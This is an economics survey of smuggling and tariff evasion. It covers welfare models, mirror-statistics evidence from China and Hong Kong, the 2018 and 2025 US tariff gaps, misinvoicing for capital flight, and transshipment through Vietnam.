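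Indonesian prices behaved much as Pitt's model predicts. From 1955 to 1964 the rubber price in Jakarta was on average almost 37 per cent above the legal return, and in the winter of 1961–62 it was nearly double. The gap for coffee jumped from 40–45 per cent in 1960–61 to over 200 per cent in 1962, when Indonesia joined the International Coffee Organization and had to limit its exports. The government gave its own estates more than a proportionate share of the quota, leaving relatively little for smallholders. Smallholders could not legally export the rest of their crop, and officials had little reason to stop them from smuggling it, since enforcement could no longer turn illegal exports into taxed ones. Pitt thought the smallholders ended up better off because of their small share of the quota.

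These figures show that smuggling raised prices for growers, but they don't measure the resources exporters used to hide it, so they cannot show that Indonesia gained overall. Part of the disparity came from the parallel premium on the dollars smuggled rubber earned. Pitt's estimate that smugglers took out 262,000 tonnes of rubber in 1960, or 41 per cent of the total trade, is even less certain. He inferred it from the effect of the black-market exchange rate on legal exports, assuming that smuggling methods and enforcement stayed the same for more than twenty years.

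### Competition and enforcement

In Pitt's model every firm smuggles, and competition passes the benefit on to growers or buyers. Jensen and colleagues also model importers who camouflage smuggled goods, but theirs have some power over the price, so the effect on welfare depends on how many such importers there are. A few smuggling firms can hold the price up and keep most of the unpaid duty, but the price falls as more enter. More competition is better for the country if hiding costs consist of bribes, which only move money around, but if hiding uses up real resources, new entrants also add to the waste.

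Jensen and colleagues tested for a price disparity in American cigarettes from 1975 to 1982, using six states that had reported serious smuggling with counterfeit tax stamps. They compared the retail price with the cost of a legal pack, including tax and distribution. The legal cost exceeded the retail price in only 7 or 16 of 48 annual observations, depending on how they estimated the cost of distribution. Pitt's model requires smuggling to push the retail price below the legal cost, and it usually did not. Jensen and colleagues' own model allows for this if only some firms smuggle, but it is also harder to refute because it fits retail prices both above and below the legal cost.

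They also found that more enforcement can make a country poorer even if enforcement is free. Suppose stricter inspections force the tea importers to pack more carefully, so that hiding a crate costs 10 pesos instead of 5. They hide 28 per cent of their crates instead of 31 per cent, but spend about 310 pesos on hiding instead of 180. The price rises to about 144.50, people buy three fewer crates, and the country's gain from smuggling falls from about 480 pesos to about 220. The result would be different if a small rise in cost made firms smuggle much less, because total spending on hiding would then fall.

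Lovely and Nelson (1995), in *Smuggling and welfare in a Ricardo‐Viner economy*, reached a similar conclusion for an economy where workers can move between industries but each industry's equipment cannot. Smuggling through legal entry points raises welfare if the benefit of a smaller price distortion exceeds the value of the resources the smuggling uses up. Stricter enforcement need not help, because smugglers may put more resources into avoiding detection. Higher fines, and other measures that change what smugglers pay but not the resources they use, should cause less of this waste, unless smugglers spend more on concealment to escape them.

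### Smuggling around a failing state

Bhagwati and Hansen assumed that smuggling costs more than legal trade. Deardorff and Stolper, in *Effects of Smuggling under African Conditions*, argued that in much of Africa it costs no more and perhaps less. Legal importers waited for permits, foreign currency and customs clearance, and spent time and money competing for official favours. Suppose 30 of the 50 pesos added to the price of a crate of legal tea are lost in these ways and 20 reach the treasury. If smuggling also costs 30 pesos a crate, smuggled tea sells for 130, and the country gains 400 pesos when smuggling replaces legal trade. If all 50 pesos had reached the treasury, the same change would have lost the country 2,600.

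Smugglers may also charge more than their costs because few people can enter the trade. In that case the excess is profit that stays in the country, much as tariff revenue would. Deardorff and Stolper repeat a story from a former governor of Gambia, who said smugglers had asked him to enforce the border more strictly because so many people had joined the business that it was no longer profitable.

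They also identified gains from smuggling that a simple tariff model leaves out. Marketing boards, state monopolies that bought export crops, paid farmers far below the world price. Farmers who could smuggle part of their cocoa earned a better average price and had reason to grow more, so the board might buy more than before. An import quota can give a domestic producer a monopoly, which smuggling breaks. Smuggling also brought in spare parts and spray pumps, whose shortage held back production elsewhere. Governments that misread the resulting decline in production might tighten the restrictions that caused it, while smuggling limited the damage.

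Deardorff and Stolper drew on field research into trade between Benin and Nigeria and on studies of other countries. By selling cocoa in the Ivory Coast, Ghanaian farmers could earn eight times as many cedis at the unofficial exchange rate as at the official one. A World Bank study by Ernesto May estimated that Ghana's underground economy grew from 1 per cent of official output in 1976 to about a third by 1982. Mali officially estimated its illegal cattle exports at three and a half times its legal ones.

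They concluded that smuggling in these conditions was "an unequivocal blessing", healthy in the way that a high fever is healthy for someone with an infection. Their evidence is too weak for so strong a conclusion. They acknowledged that their knowledge of the cost of smuggling was "more anecdotal than systematic", and the existence of large illegal flows is not enough to establish whether a country gained. If farmers do not grow more when prices rise, smuggling cocoa only moves profit from the marketing board to smugglers. The argument is most persuasive for countries such as Guinea and Uganda, where the legal economy had almost stopped working and there was little legal trade left to divert.

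### Costa Rica's avocados

In 2015 Costa Rica stopped importing Mexican avocados, saying they might carry sunblotch, an avocado tree disease. Mexico had supplied 80 per cent of the 12,563 tonnes Costa Rica imported in 2014, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rican importers decry black market avocados 1 year after ban* (2016). That is about 10,000 tonnes, while local growers produced at most 2,000. Mexican fruit could still legally cross Costa Rica on its way to Panama. Importers quoted in ITFNet's *Costa Rica ban on Mexican avocado increases prices by 90* (2016) said smugglers were bringing it back, and the head of their association said several people had offered him some.

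Metivier and Bouët (2018), in *Is smuggling welfare-improving?*, combined data on trade, production and prices with a model of the avocado market. They estimated that smugglers brought in between 4,668 and 10,232 tonnes a year, replacing between just under half and all of the former legal trade with Mexico. They found that smuggling necessarily left Costa Rica better off than it would have been under the ban without smuggling, but in most cases still worse off than before the ban.

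The first result resembles Bhagwati and Hansen's Theorem VIII, but that theorem concerns a country with no legal imports of the good, whereas Costa Rica still imported avocados legally from Peru and Chile. Smuggled Mexican fruit probably replaced some of these imports, and if they were subject to duty, the treasury lost revenue. The theorem's logic holds fully only if that duty was small or few buyers switched. Metivier and Bouët derived the welfare gain from their model, so their tonnage estimates indicate the size of the gain but do not independently test whether there was one.

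They also found that smuggling could sometimes leave Costa Rica better off than free trade would, which is impossible in the small-country model. This could happen if the cost of smuggling was low and enforcement weak, because Costa Rica's terms of trade improved, meaning it got its imports more cheaply relative to its exports. The result requires Costa Rica's purchases to affect the price it pays for avocados, which is a strong assumption for a country that bought about 10,000 tonnes a year from one of the world's main exporters.

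The calculation also leaves out the risk of disease. Ferrier (2008), an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, noted that most earlier work on smuggling and welfare dealt with tariffs, while goods that carry pests can reduce farm output and put a country's own exports at risk. If smuggled avocados had spread sunblotch, the damage could have exceeded the benefit of cheaper fruit. But the danger was poorly established. In 2022 a World Trade Organization panel found that Costa Rica's risk assessment lacked a sufficient scientific basis, as Shields (2022) reported in *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica over avocados*, though this did not show that the fruit was safe. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, then announced that he would lift the ban, according to LatinNews.

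### What decides the sign

One calculation covers all the tea examples in which legal trade wastes nothing. Let *S* be the number of smuggled crates and *r* the resources used up in smuggling each one. Let *N* be the number of extra crates people buy because of smuggling, and *a* the average amount by which buyers value those crates above the world price. The country's gain is *aN* − *rS*, so smuggling makes it richer when

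*N*/*S* > *r*/*a*

The left side is the share of smuggled goods that add to imports instead of replacing legal ones. When smuggling coexists with legal trade and leaves the price unchanged, that share is zero and the country must lose. Under a complete ban the share is one, and the country gains because people buy smuggled tea only when they value it at more than its cost. With camouflaged tea the share is about 39 per cent and *r*/*a* is about 11 per cent, so the country gains. Where legal trade is wasteful, as Deardorff and Stolper described, *r* is only the extra cost of smuggling over legal trade, which may be zero or negative.

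Smuggling can therefore be expensive for the smuggler without being expensive for the country. If a trader pays 40 pesos in bribes and 5 for packing, the country loses only the 5, provided that the officials live there and nobody spends resources competing for the bribes.

The sum gives a peso of government revenue the same weight as a peso gained by buyers. In the camouflage example, buyers gain about 760 pesos and the treasury loses about 280, even after it sells the seized tea. If the government can replace that revenue only with a more damaging tax, the loss should get more weight. With goods such as diseased fruit, each extra crate may also harm people who never bought it, and that harm has to be subtracted from *a*. If the harm is large enough, *a* becomes negative and smuggling makes the country poorer even under a complete ban.

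## How strongly does evasion respond to the tariff?

The break-even formula predicts that importers evade more when a tariff rises. This is hard to test because nobody keeps a record of successful evasion. Earlier studies of income tax used audits of random samples of American tax returns, but people who face different tax rates also have different incomes, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Clotfelter (1983) found that evasion rose with the tax rate, but Feinstein (1991) found that it fell. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2001) uses customs data instead. A government taxes thousands of products at different rates, and its trading partner keeps a separate record of the same shipments.

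### Two records of the same shipment

Suppose Hong Kong records exports of cotton shirts to mainland China worth 100 dollars, and China records imports of 70 dollars. Importers may have hidden the other 30. Economists call such paired records mirror statistics. The evasion gap is the logarithm of recorded exports minus the logarithm of recorded imports, which here is about 0.36. Because the gap uses logarithms, a rise of 0.01 means that declared imports have fallen by about 1 per cent relative to exports.

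The two records can also differ for innocent reasons. Many countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports. If the shirts cost 5 dollars to ship, an honest importer declares 105 dollars, and one who hides 5 dollars' worth declares 100, which matches the export record. Goods that leave port in late December may arrive in January, so the two countries count them in different years. Clerks sometimes enter the wrong product code. For some products in Fisman and Wei's data, China recorded the weight and Hong Kong the number of items.

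Re-exports were the most serious problem with the data. Hong Kong re-exports many of the goods it imports, and its direct exports made up, on average, only 17 per cent of its shipments of each product to China. Chinese customs officers were supposed to record re-exported goods under their country of origin, but they sometimes failed to. Taiwan, which did not allow direct trade with China, sent many goods through Hong Kong, and traders sometimes changed the labels on the way. As a result, China's recorded imports from Hong Kong exceeded Hong Kong's recorded direct exports, and the average gap was −0.62. Taken literally, this would mean that importers declared nearly twice as much as they brought in.

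A single gap is therefore weak evidence of fraud, so the method compares gaps across products. China taxed a product at the same rate whether it came from Hong Kong or from Taiwan through Hong Kong. Importers gained nothing by confusing the two, so this confusion should be no worse for heavily taxed goods. If the gap still widens as the tax rises, evasion is the likely reason. An innocent difference that varies with the tax rate can still distort the result. For example, if heavily taxed goods also cost more to ship, freight will hide some of the evasion.

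### Chinese imports from Hong Kong

Fisman and Wei matched the two records for 2,043 products in 1998. The tax on each product, the Chinese tariff plus value-added tax, averaged 36 per cent. They found that each additional percentage point of tax widened the gap by 0.028, or about 3 per cent. The tax rate explained only 1.5 per cent of the variation in the gap because the data are noisy, but the slope was more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The slope rose slightly when they dropped products for which Hong Kong's direct exports were a tiny share of the total.

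China exempted many imports from tariffs, for example because the importer would re-export them, and the exempt share averaged 78 per cent. For products that were entirely exempt, the tax rate had practically no effect on the gap. This is what one would expect if evasion explains the main result, and it is hard to explain by freight costs or clerical errors. For products with no exemptions, the estimated slope was about 26, which Fisman and Wei considered unreasonably large. It was still 16 after they removed outliers.

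China also cut many tariffs on 1 October 1997. Fisman and Wei compared how each product's tax and gap changed between 1997 and 1998, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between products, such as bulk. The slope was slightly smaller but still statistically significant. The test is rough because they had to estimate the 1997 tax as a weighted average of the rates before and after the cut, and importers who expected the cut may have delayed their shipments.

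Evasion responded little to the tax rate below about 34 per cent, the median. It rose steeply just above that level, and the effect weakened again at the highest rates. The break-even formula predicts this kind of threshold, and Fisman and Wei likewise suggested that evasion has fixed costs. They added that the pattern would also arise if the chance of detection stayed about the same as taxes rose, since the benefit of evasion would then grow faster than its cost.

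Yitzhaki argued that a higher tax should not encourage evasion when the penalty is a multiple of the evaded tax. Fisman and Wei say that Chinese penalties did depend on the evaded tax, yet evasion rose with the rate. One reason may be that Chinese customs could also confiscate the goods, in which case Yitzhaki's result holds only in part. The courts had a lot of discretion over the rest of the punishment, and had executed some traders for evading tariffs.

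### Right quantity, wrong name

An importer can declare too few goods, too low a price, or the wrong product. Fisman and Wei separated these by also estimating the effect of the average tax on similar products, those under the same four-digit customs heading. If importers relabel goods, the gap for a product should widen when its own tax rises and narrow when the tax on similar products rises, because relabelling then saves less tax.

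| Effect of one more percentage point of tax | Gap in value | Gap in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| On the product itself | +6.3% | +7.6% |
| On similar products | −3.6% | −7.4% |
| On both together | +2.7% | +0.2% |

The bottom row is the sum of the other two. When the tax rose on a whole group of similar products, importers still declared about the right total quantity but a lower value. When it rose on one product alone, they declared much of that product under another category. This relabelling leads China to record more imports in the other category than Hong Kong records as exports.

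A government that taxes similar goods at the same rate removes the reason to relabel them, but not the reason to understate their price. The result also suggests that few of the goods that Hong Kong recorded as exports went around Chinese customs altogether, since those goods would have been missing from the quantities China recorded. Mirror statistics cannot detect cargo that avoids customs on both sides, because it appears in neither record.

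### What the slope means for revenue

Fisman and Wei described their result as a 3 per cent rise in evasion for each percentage point of tax. More exactly, each point lowers declared imports by 3 per cent relative to true imports, and the undeclared amount can grow much faster than that. Suppose true imports are 100, the tax is 30 per cent and importers declare 70, so the government collects 21. If the tax rises to 40 per cent and each extra point cuts the remaining declared imports by about 3 per cent, importers declare about 52 and revenue falls to 20.7.

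| Tax rate | Declared imports | Undeclared imports | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94 | 6 | 18.9 |
| 30% | 70 | 30 | 21.0 |
| 33.3% | 63 | 37 | 21.1 |
| 40% | 52 | 48 | 20.7 |
| 50% | 38 | 62 | 19.2 |

When the tax rises from 30 to 40 per cent, undeclared imports increase by 60 per cent, while revenue barely changes. Revenue peaks at a tax of one third, where a one-point increase raises the rate by 3 per cent and reduces declared imports by 3 per cent. Since the average Chinese tax was 36.1 per cent, Fisman and Wei concluded that a further increase would reduce revenue.

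This conclusion is less certain than the existence of the slope. The estimated slope of 2.82 puts the revenue peak at a tax of 35.5 per cent, almost equal to the average tax. The usual margin of error for the slope runs from about 1.3 to 4.4, which puts the peak anywhere between 23 and 77 per cent. The calculation also assumes that true imports stay the same as the tax changes. If people buy less of a good when its price rises, revenue peaks at a lower rate. If true imports in the example fell to 95 when the tax rose to 40 per cent, revenue would be 19.7.

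The slope also cannot be constant at every rate. In the example, a constant slope would imply that importers declare more than the 100 they brought in at any tax below about 18 per cent. This is one reason to take seriously Fisman and Wei's finding that importers responded little at low rates.

### Which goods, and under whose enforcement

A slope of 3 is an average over goods that are easy to check and goods that are not. A customs officer can compare the declared price of copper with a published price, but a designer lamp has no such benchmark. *"De Minimis" Trade is not Minimal* (Deng, Li and Zhu, 2024) reports that Javorcik and Narciso (2008) applied the mirror method to trade between Germany and ten Eastern European countries from 1992 to 2003. They found that differentiated products, which vary in design and quality and have no reference price, gave importers more scope to understate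 values. In the break-even formula, the chance of detection is lower for the lamp than for the copper, even if the tariff, the fine and the officer are the same.

In the same year, Mishra, Subramanian and Topalova studied India's trade reforms of the 1990s. *Estimating Tax-Dependent Compliance* (Bibler, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists that study with later ones in which tougher enforcement, simpler procedures or digital customs systems reduced evasion.

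Stricter enforcement can also weaken the effect of the tariff on evasion. The tea importer in the earlier example hid 30 of 100 crates under a duty of 50 pesos. If the duty rises to 60, the importer hides about 34, and declared imports fall about 6 per cent, from 70 crates to 66. If customs inspects twice as thoroughly, so that the chance of losing a hidden crate equals the hidden share instead of half of it, the importer hides 15 crates at a duty of 50 and about 17 at a duty of 60. Declared imports then fall by less than 3 per cent.

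The slope of evasion against the tariff depends on the chance of detection, the fine, the cost of concealment and the type of goods, so an estimate from one border may not apply at another. Many combinations of these factors would produce a slope of 3, so a government cannot tell from the slope alone whether it needs more inspectors, larger fines or a lower tariff.

### How much of the tariff importers actually pay

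The mirror method shows how evasion changes with the tariff, but not how much evasion there is at any given tariff. In Fisman and Wei's data, the confusion over re-exports shifted every gap by an unknown amount, so the average gap could be negative while evasion was widespread. Bibler and colleagues tried to estimate the level of evasion from how much buyers cut their purchases when tariffs rose.

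Bibler and colleagues used the 2018 trade war, when China, Canada, Mexico, the European Union, Turkey and Russia retaliated against American tariffs. The average tariff on the affected American goods rose from 6 to 20 per cent. An importer who avoids part of a tariff faces a smaller increase in cost, and should cut purchases by less than one who pays in full. To use this idea, they needed to know how much buyers cut back for a given increase in cost.

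Bibler and colleagues used fuel prices to estimate how foreign purchases of American goods respond to price. When fossil fuels become more expensive, costs rise most in industries that use a lot of them, for reasons unrelated to foreign demand for their products. By comparing industries month by month, they estimated that a 1 per cent increase in price reduces foreign purchases by about 1.7 per cent. If a tariff should add 10 per cent to the price and importers pay all of it, purchases should fall by about 17 per cent. If purchases fall by only 9 per cent, importers have behaved as if the tariff were 5.3 per cent, so compliance is 53 per cent.

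On this measure, compliance was about 78 per cent before the trade war and fell to about 53 per cent after it. Each extra point of tariff reduced compliance by 1 to 2 percentage points. These figures imply that the effective tariff importers paid rose from about 4.7 per cent to 10.6 per cent, an increase of about 6 points, while the official tariff rose by 14 points. The governments still collected more per unit, but Bibler and colleagues estimated that the fall in compliance cost them about 3.5 billion dollars in revenue in 2019. That was 36 per cent of the total shortfall, and the rest came from non-compliance that existed before the trade war.

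The measure counts legal avoidance as well as evasion, so a 25-point fall in compliance doesn't mean that fraud rose by 25 points. Importers can claim duty refunds on materials that go into exported goods, keep goods duty-free in bonded warehouses, or use schemes that exempt factories producing for export. Compliance was lower for intermediate goods, such as parts and materials, which often qualify for these schemes.

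The method also counts any unexpectedly weak response to a tariff as non-compliance, although a buyer who had signed a contract or expected the tariff to end soon might pay it in full and keep buying. But estimated compliance was close to 100 per cent for homogeneous goods, such as standard commodities, and much lower for differentiated goods. This matches Javorcik and Narciso's result from a different method, and buyers being slow to adjust would not obviously produce it on its own. Estimated compliance also approached 100 per cent as tariffs approached zero, as it should if people avoid tariffs to save money.

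Bibler and colleagues report that evasion rises by 3 to 9 per cent per point of tariff in their study and by 3 per cent in Fisman and Wei's. These are different quantities, because Fisman and Wei's 3 per cent refers to declared imports. A fairer comparison applies a 3 per cent fall per point of tariff to the compliance rate, which is a loss of 2.3 points at 78 per cent compliance and 1.6 points at 53 per cent. Fisman and Wei's estimate for China in 1998 is therefore at or slightly above the top of the range for 2018, although the later measure is broader.

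Evasion of US tariffs also increased during the trade war, according to Che and colleagues (2025), whose findings Bibler and colleagues report. It rose more for intermediate goods and for importers with larger tariff bills. Duty-free schemes may therefore not be the only reason for low compliance on intermediate goods. The value of US customs enforcement actions rose from $15 million in 2018 to $215 million in 2020, but this could reflect more evasion, more effort by officers, or both.

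### The 112 billion dollar gap

In the mirror statistics for 2025, when the United States raised its tariffs again, China reported exporting 112 billion dollars more to the United States than American customs recorded as imports. Bloomberg's *China's $112 billion cargo gap shows record US tariff evasion* (February 2026) said this might mean that up to a quarter of China's shipments had escaped the tariffs. The gap was 26 billion dollars wider than in 2024, according to ABS News Service's *Tariff Evasion Rises as Importers Slash Declared Values to Cut Costs* (2026), a republished New York Times article.

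Before the tariffs of 2018, American customs recorded more imports from China than China recorded as exports to the United States. In 2018 it recorded 505 billion dollars, about 72 billion more than China did. By 2024 it recorded 439 billion, 85 billion less than China did. *U.S. Imports from China Have Fallen by Less Than U.S. Data Indicate* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, measured the shift in the gap from its average before 2018 at 158 billion. The headline figure of 112 billion therefore understates how much the records have shifted, but much of it is not fraud.

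The same post gives a partial breakdown for 2020. American importers under-reported goods by about 55 billion dollars to save on tariffs, and Chinese exporters overstated their sales by about 12 billion to claim tax rebates. At the average statutory tariff of 17.5 per cent, the under-reporting would have cost the US Treasury about 9.6 billion. This is close to the 10 billion loss reported in Liberty Street Economics' *What Happened to the U.S. Deficit with China* (2021), but both figures come from the same line of research, so neither independently confirms the other.

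Small parcels are probably the largest part of the gap not caused by evasion. Until 2025 a person in the United States could import up to 800 dollars' worth of goods a day free of duty and with little paperwork. American import statistics excluded these parcels, while China counted at least some of them as exports. Deng and colleagues estimated that such parcels from China grew from 6.4 billion dollars in 2016 to 45.5 billion in 2020. They multiplied the value of all small parcels by the share of parcels that came from China, which assumes that Chinese parcels were worth as much as others. The 2025 post from the New York Fed put the total for 2024 at more than 50 billion. Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in MishTalk's *The US Trade Deficit with China is Understated*, put it at 60 billion or more.

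These parcels violate an assumption of the mirror method. Fisman and Wei could treat innocent differences as unrelated to the tax, but duty-free parcels are most attractive when tariffs are high, so legal parcels widen the gap just as evasion would. Setser pointed out that China's recorded exports exceeded American imports only in categories subject to the new tariffs, and only after the tariffs began. An executive briefing by the US International Trade Commission found a similar change in car parts from 2020. This is good evidence that the tariffs caused much of the gap, but it does not separate fraud from legal avoidance. Tariffs also did not cause all the growth in parcels, since Deng and colleagues attributed more than three quarters of the increase between 2016 and 2019 to a fall in the non-tariff costs of sending goods by parcel instead of ordinary freight.

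The government ended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025 and for all countries in August (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal 2026, *Tariffs in 2025*). The gap then widened, although ending the exemption should have narrowed it. Suppose that 50 billion dollars of parcels went uncounted in 2024, and that the same flow continued through April 2025 and then stopped. Parcels would account for about 17 billion of the 2025 gap, and the rest of the gap would have grown from about 36 billion to 95 billion. The true change was probably smaller, because China never counted all the parcels and some may have stayed out of American records after May. But parcels seem unlikely to explain the increase.

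Lower declared values are a more likely explanation. The average declared value of goods in a 20-foot container from China fell by nearly 40 per cent between January 2025 and February 2026, while the average for containers from other countries stayed about the same, according to figures from the trade-data company ImportGenius in the New York Times article. Setser warned in the article that China was also selling fewer expensive electronics to the United States, which would lower the average without any evasion. ImportGenius's research director replied that too few electronics travelled by sea to explain much of the fall.

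Some of these reductions are legal. An importer of a $20 toy may be able to show that $14 of its price is for the brand and pay duty on only $6. Other reductions are almost certainly fraud. An executive at a mattress company said competitors were declaring prices that were a tenth or a twentieth of the usual cost.

Bloomberg's report notes that Federal Reserve research on the first trade war attributed nearly two thirds of such gaps to tariff evasion. Two thirds of 112 billion would be about 75 billion, but the share has probably changed, since the parcel exemption has ended and tariffs are much higher. Liberty Street Economics' *In What Ways Has U.S. Trade with China Changed?* (2026) adds that American customs now records more imports from Vietnam than Vietnam reports as exports. This is consistent with importers trying to reduce their tariff bills, since the effective tariff on dutiable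 goods was 34 per cent for China and 25 per cent for South-East Asia. The extra imports could be Chinese products with a false origin. White House estimates of this practice run from 34.2 to 303 billion dollars a year, according to AP's *Trump White House says it’s losing $19B-$26B a year in revenue* (2026).

The figures for 2024 and 2025 also allow a rough estimate of how strongly American importers responded. Recorded imports from China fell by nearly a third in 2025, to perhaps 300 billion dollars, while China's own figure would have been about 412 billion. The American figure therefore fell from 84 per cent of the Chinese one to about 73 per cent, a relative drop of about 13 per cent. The tariff rose by about 16 points, from an average statutory rate of 17.5 per cent to an effective rate of 34 per cent on dutiable goods. The drop was thus a little under 1 per cent for each point of tariff,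 compared with the 3 per cent that Fisman and Wei found in China. This estimate is crude because statutory and effective rates are measured differently, and the end of the parcel exemption probably hid part of the response by bringing some goods back into the American statistics.

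## How does value leak through legal gateways?

Most of the evasion that Fisman and Wei found in China took place at customs, where importers presented real goods with false paperwork. Economists call this misinvoicing, which means declaring a false price, quantity, product or origin for a shipment that passes through a legal gateway.

Misinvoicing is cheap because the trader uses the same ship, port and customs broker as an honest rival, and the only extra cost is a false document. If the price or origin is false, an officer who opens the container still finds the goods listed on the form. Suppose false papers cost 1 per cent of the value of the goods, officers catch one false declaration in fifty, and the fine equals the value of the goods. The break-even price gap is then about 5 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the smuggler in the earlier example. A tariff too low to make that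 smuggling profitable can therefore still be worth evading through misinvoicing.

### What each false statement evades

| False statement | What the trader gains |
|---|---|
| Import price too low | Pays less tariff |
| Import price too high | Moves money abroad past exchange controls |
| Export price too low | Pays less export tax and keeps part of the proceeds abroad |
| Export price too high | Collects a larger tax rebate or subsidy |
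| Quantity too low | Pays less tariff or export tax, or fits more goods under a quota |
| Wrong product | Pays the lower rate on a similar good |
| Wrong country of origin | Escapes a duty or quota aimed at one country |

Customs can check the quantity by weighing the cargo, and can often check the product by looking at it. A declared price is harder to disprove, at least for differentiated goods. An American importer who buys through a middleman can also sometimes legally declare the price the factory charged the middleman, which is lower than what the importer paid.

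Declaring a false country of origin is worthwhile only when a government treats imports from some countries differently. The United States has long done so through anti-dumping duties, extra charges on goods that foreign firms sell too cheaply. A White House report of August 2026 lists rates of up to 337 per cent on quartz surfaces from China, with a separate duty of up to 191 per cent to offset subsidies. Since 2018, tariffs on Chinese goods have extended the same incentive to most of what China sells to the United States.

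### Moving a million dollars abroad

Suppose a government sells dollars at 10 pesos each, but only for approved purposes such as imports. On the unofficial market a dollar costs 15 pesos, a parallel premium of 50 per cent. A factory owner wants to move 1 million dollars into a foreign bank account, which the law forbids.

The owner orders machines worth 2 million dollars and asks the foreign supplier to invoice them at 3 million. The central bank sees a genuine import order and sells the owner 3 million dollars for 30 million pesos. The supplier keeps 2 million and pays the other million into the owner's account abroad. The machines arrive, and their papers match the bank's records.

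The extra million dollars cost the owner 10 million pesos at the official rate. If the tariff on machines is 5 per cent, the inflated price also adds 0.5 million pesos in duty. The same dollars would have cost 15 million pesos on the unofficial market, so the owner saves 4.5 million, less any fee the supplier charges. The owner can also report higher costs and pay less tax on profits. The central bank has lost a million dollars in reserves and received no goods for them.

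If the tariff is 60 per cent, the owner would do better to understate the price. Overstating it would add 6 million pesos in duty and bring the cost of moving the million dollars to 16 million pesos, which is more than the unofficial price. An invoice for 1 million dollars saves 6 million pesos in duty. The owner then has to buy the missing million dollars unofficially for 5 million pesos more than the official price, which leaves a gain of 1 million pesos.

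Leaving aside fees and the risk of detection, importers gain by overstating prices when the parallel premium is higher than the tariff, and by understating them when the tariff is higher. A government that exempts machinery from tariffs to help its industry therefore also makes machinery imports a good channel for capital flight. If it tightens exchange controls and the premium rises, some importers may switch from understating prices to overstating them, and customs revenue may rise while reserves fall.

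### Looking for false invoices in trade statistics

If the machine supplier tells its own customs service the truth, the exporting country records 2 million dollars and the importing country records 3 million, so the evasion gap is about −0.41. An importer who understates a price pushes the gap upward, so the two frauds partly cancel in an average. If the supplier shows its own customs the false invoice, both countries record 3 million and there is no gap.

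In 1964 Jagdish Bhagwati compared Turkey's import records with the export records of its suppliers, and treated unusual differences as a sign of faked invoices. In 2021 Global Financial Integrity, a research group in Washington, applied the same idea to 134 developing countries. It estimated the gaps in their 2018 trade records at about 1.6 trillion dollars, and described them as potential misinvoicing.

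The economist Volker Nitsch has argued that totals of this kind are very weak evidence of illicit flows. Suppose a country sells 100 million dollars' worth of copper to a trading house in Switzerland, with no fraud involved, and the ship takes it to China. The exporting country may record a sale to Switzerland, though the copper never goes there, while China records an import from the exporting country. That produces a gap of 100 million dollars with Switzerland and an opposite gap with China. The two sum to zero, but an estimate that adds up only the positive gaps will count 100 million dollars as misinvoicing.

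Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson found that gaps between countries' records vary with tariffs, taxes, corruption and auditing standards. This is good evidence that some firms misreport on purpose, but innocent differences also contribute to the gaps. Fisman and Wei's slope filters these out by comparing products. The 1.6 trillion figure is much less reliable because it is a worldwide total with no such comparison.

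### Middlemen in Hong Kong

Many traders leave the false paperwork to specialists. Entrepôt trade, in which a place imports goods to re-export them, gives them a natural base. Around the turn of the century, about 23 percent by value of the goods that the United States sold to mainland China went through Hong Kong. Economists usually explained this by cheaper transport or by Hong Kong traders' skill in matching buyers with sellers.

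Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008), in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, proposed that some of the skill of Hong Kong's traders lay in avoiding Chinese tariffs. China charged the same tariff whether goods came directly or through Hong Kong, so there was no legal tax reason to send heavily taxed products through Hong Kong. Yet in exports from 29 countries to China between 1996 and 2001, the share that went through Hong Kong rose by 0.29 percentage points for each extra point of tariff. At the average tariff of 19 per cent, this comes to 5.5 points, or almost a quarter of the indirect trade.

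The pattern held for standard commodities as well as for differentiated goods, which need more expert sorting, so expertise in quality is unlikely to explain it. It was absent for products almost entirely exempt from tariffs and for goods sent through Singapore, which offered less scope for evasion. The size of the effect is less certain. When Fisman and colleagues compared each product only with itself over time, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.17 points. On that estimate, evasion would account for about 9 to 14 per cent of the indirect trade.

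An exporter with no contacts in Chinese customs could sell to a trader who had them. The US Department of Agriculture reported in 1997 that shipping a 40-foot container of fresh fruit from Hong Kong to a city in the Pearl River Delta through "unofficial channels" cost $4,000 to $6,000, usually much less than the official route. At a flat price per container, the saving is greatest on the most valuable and most heavily taxed cargo.

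### Giving goods a new nationality

To avoid a tariff aimed at one country, a trader needs to disguise where goods came from, which Hong Kong's middlemen did not need to do. Transshipment means sending goods to their destination through a third country, and it is usually legal. It becomes evasion when the trader claims the third country as the origin without doing enough work there. American customs law requires a "substantial transformation" of the product, a standard judges have developed case by case.

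Freund (2025), in *The China Wash*, describes a Chinese company that sold car steering hoses to the United States until the 2018 tariffs. A manufacturer in Thailand then took over its American customers, while a second Thai firm imported hoses from China. Investigators found that the same people owned and ran both Thai firms from one building, and that the Thai and Chinese hoses were materially identical.

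To estimate how common this is, Freund looked for products that met four conditions. The United States had put one of the new tariffs on the Chinese version. A third country was replacing China in the American market while buying more of the product from China. China was gaining ground on that country everywhere else, which suggests it had not simply become a better producer than China. The country's imports of the product from China were at least three quarters as large as its sales of the product to the United States.

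By this test, transshipment through Vietnam rose from very little in 2017 to 7.5 per cent of Vietnam's exports to the United States in 2020, then declined. The share for Mexico never exceeded 1.5 per cent. By 2022, transshipment was worth about 5 billion dollars a year through each country. The test can count legitimate processing as fraud if the product keeps the same code afterwards. This can happen with solar panels, the largest item for Vietnam, because one code covers both the cells and the finished panels.

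*Exports in Disguise?* (Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, 2025) uses records of individual shipments into and out of Vietnam to measure rerouting at the country, province and firm levels. Suppose that in one quarter Vietnam imports 60 containers of a lamp model from China and exports 100 containers of the same model to the United States. The country-level measure counts 60 containers as rerouted. If 50 of the 60 went to shops in Hanoi and 10 entered the province that exported the lamps, the province-level measure counts 10. If one firm in that province imported the lamps and another exported them, the firm-level measure counts none.

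For 2021 the three measures give 15.9, 6.3 and 1.6 billion dollars, or 16.5, 6.5 and 1.7 per cent of Vietnam's exports to the United States. Iyoha and colleagues prefer the middle figure. The widest measure includes lamps that stayed in Vietnam, and the narrowest misses arrangements like the one with the steering hoses. The middle figure is close to Freund's, which comes from a different method.

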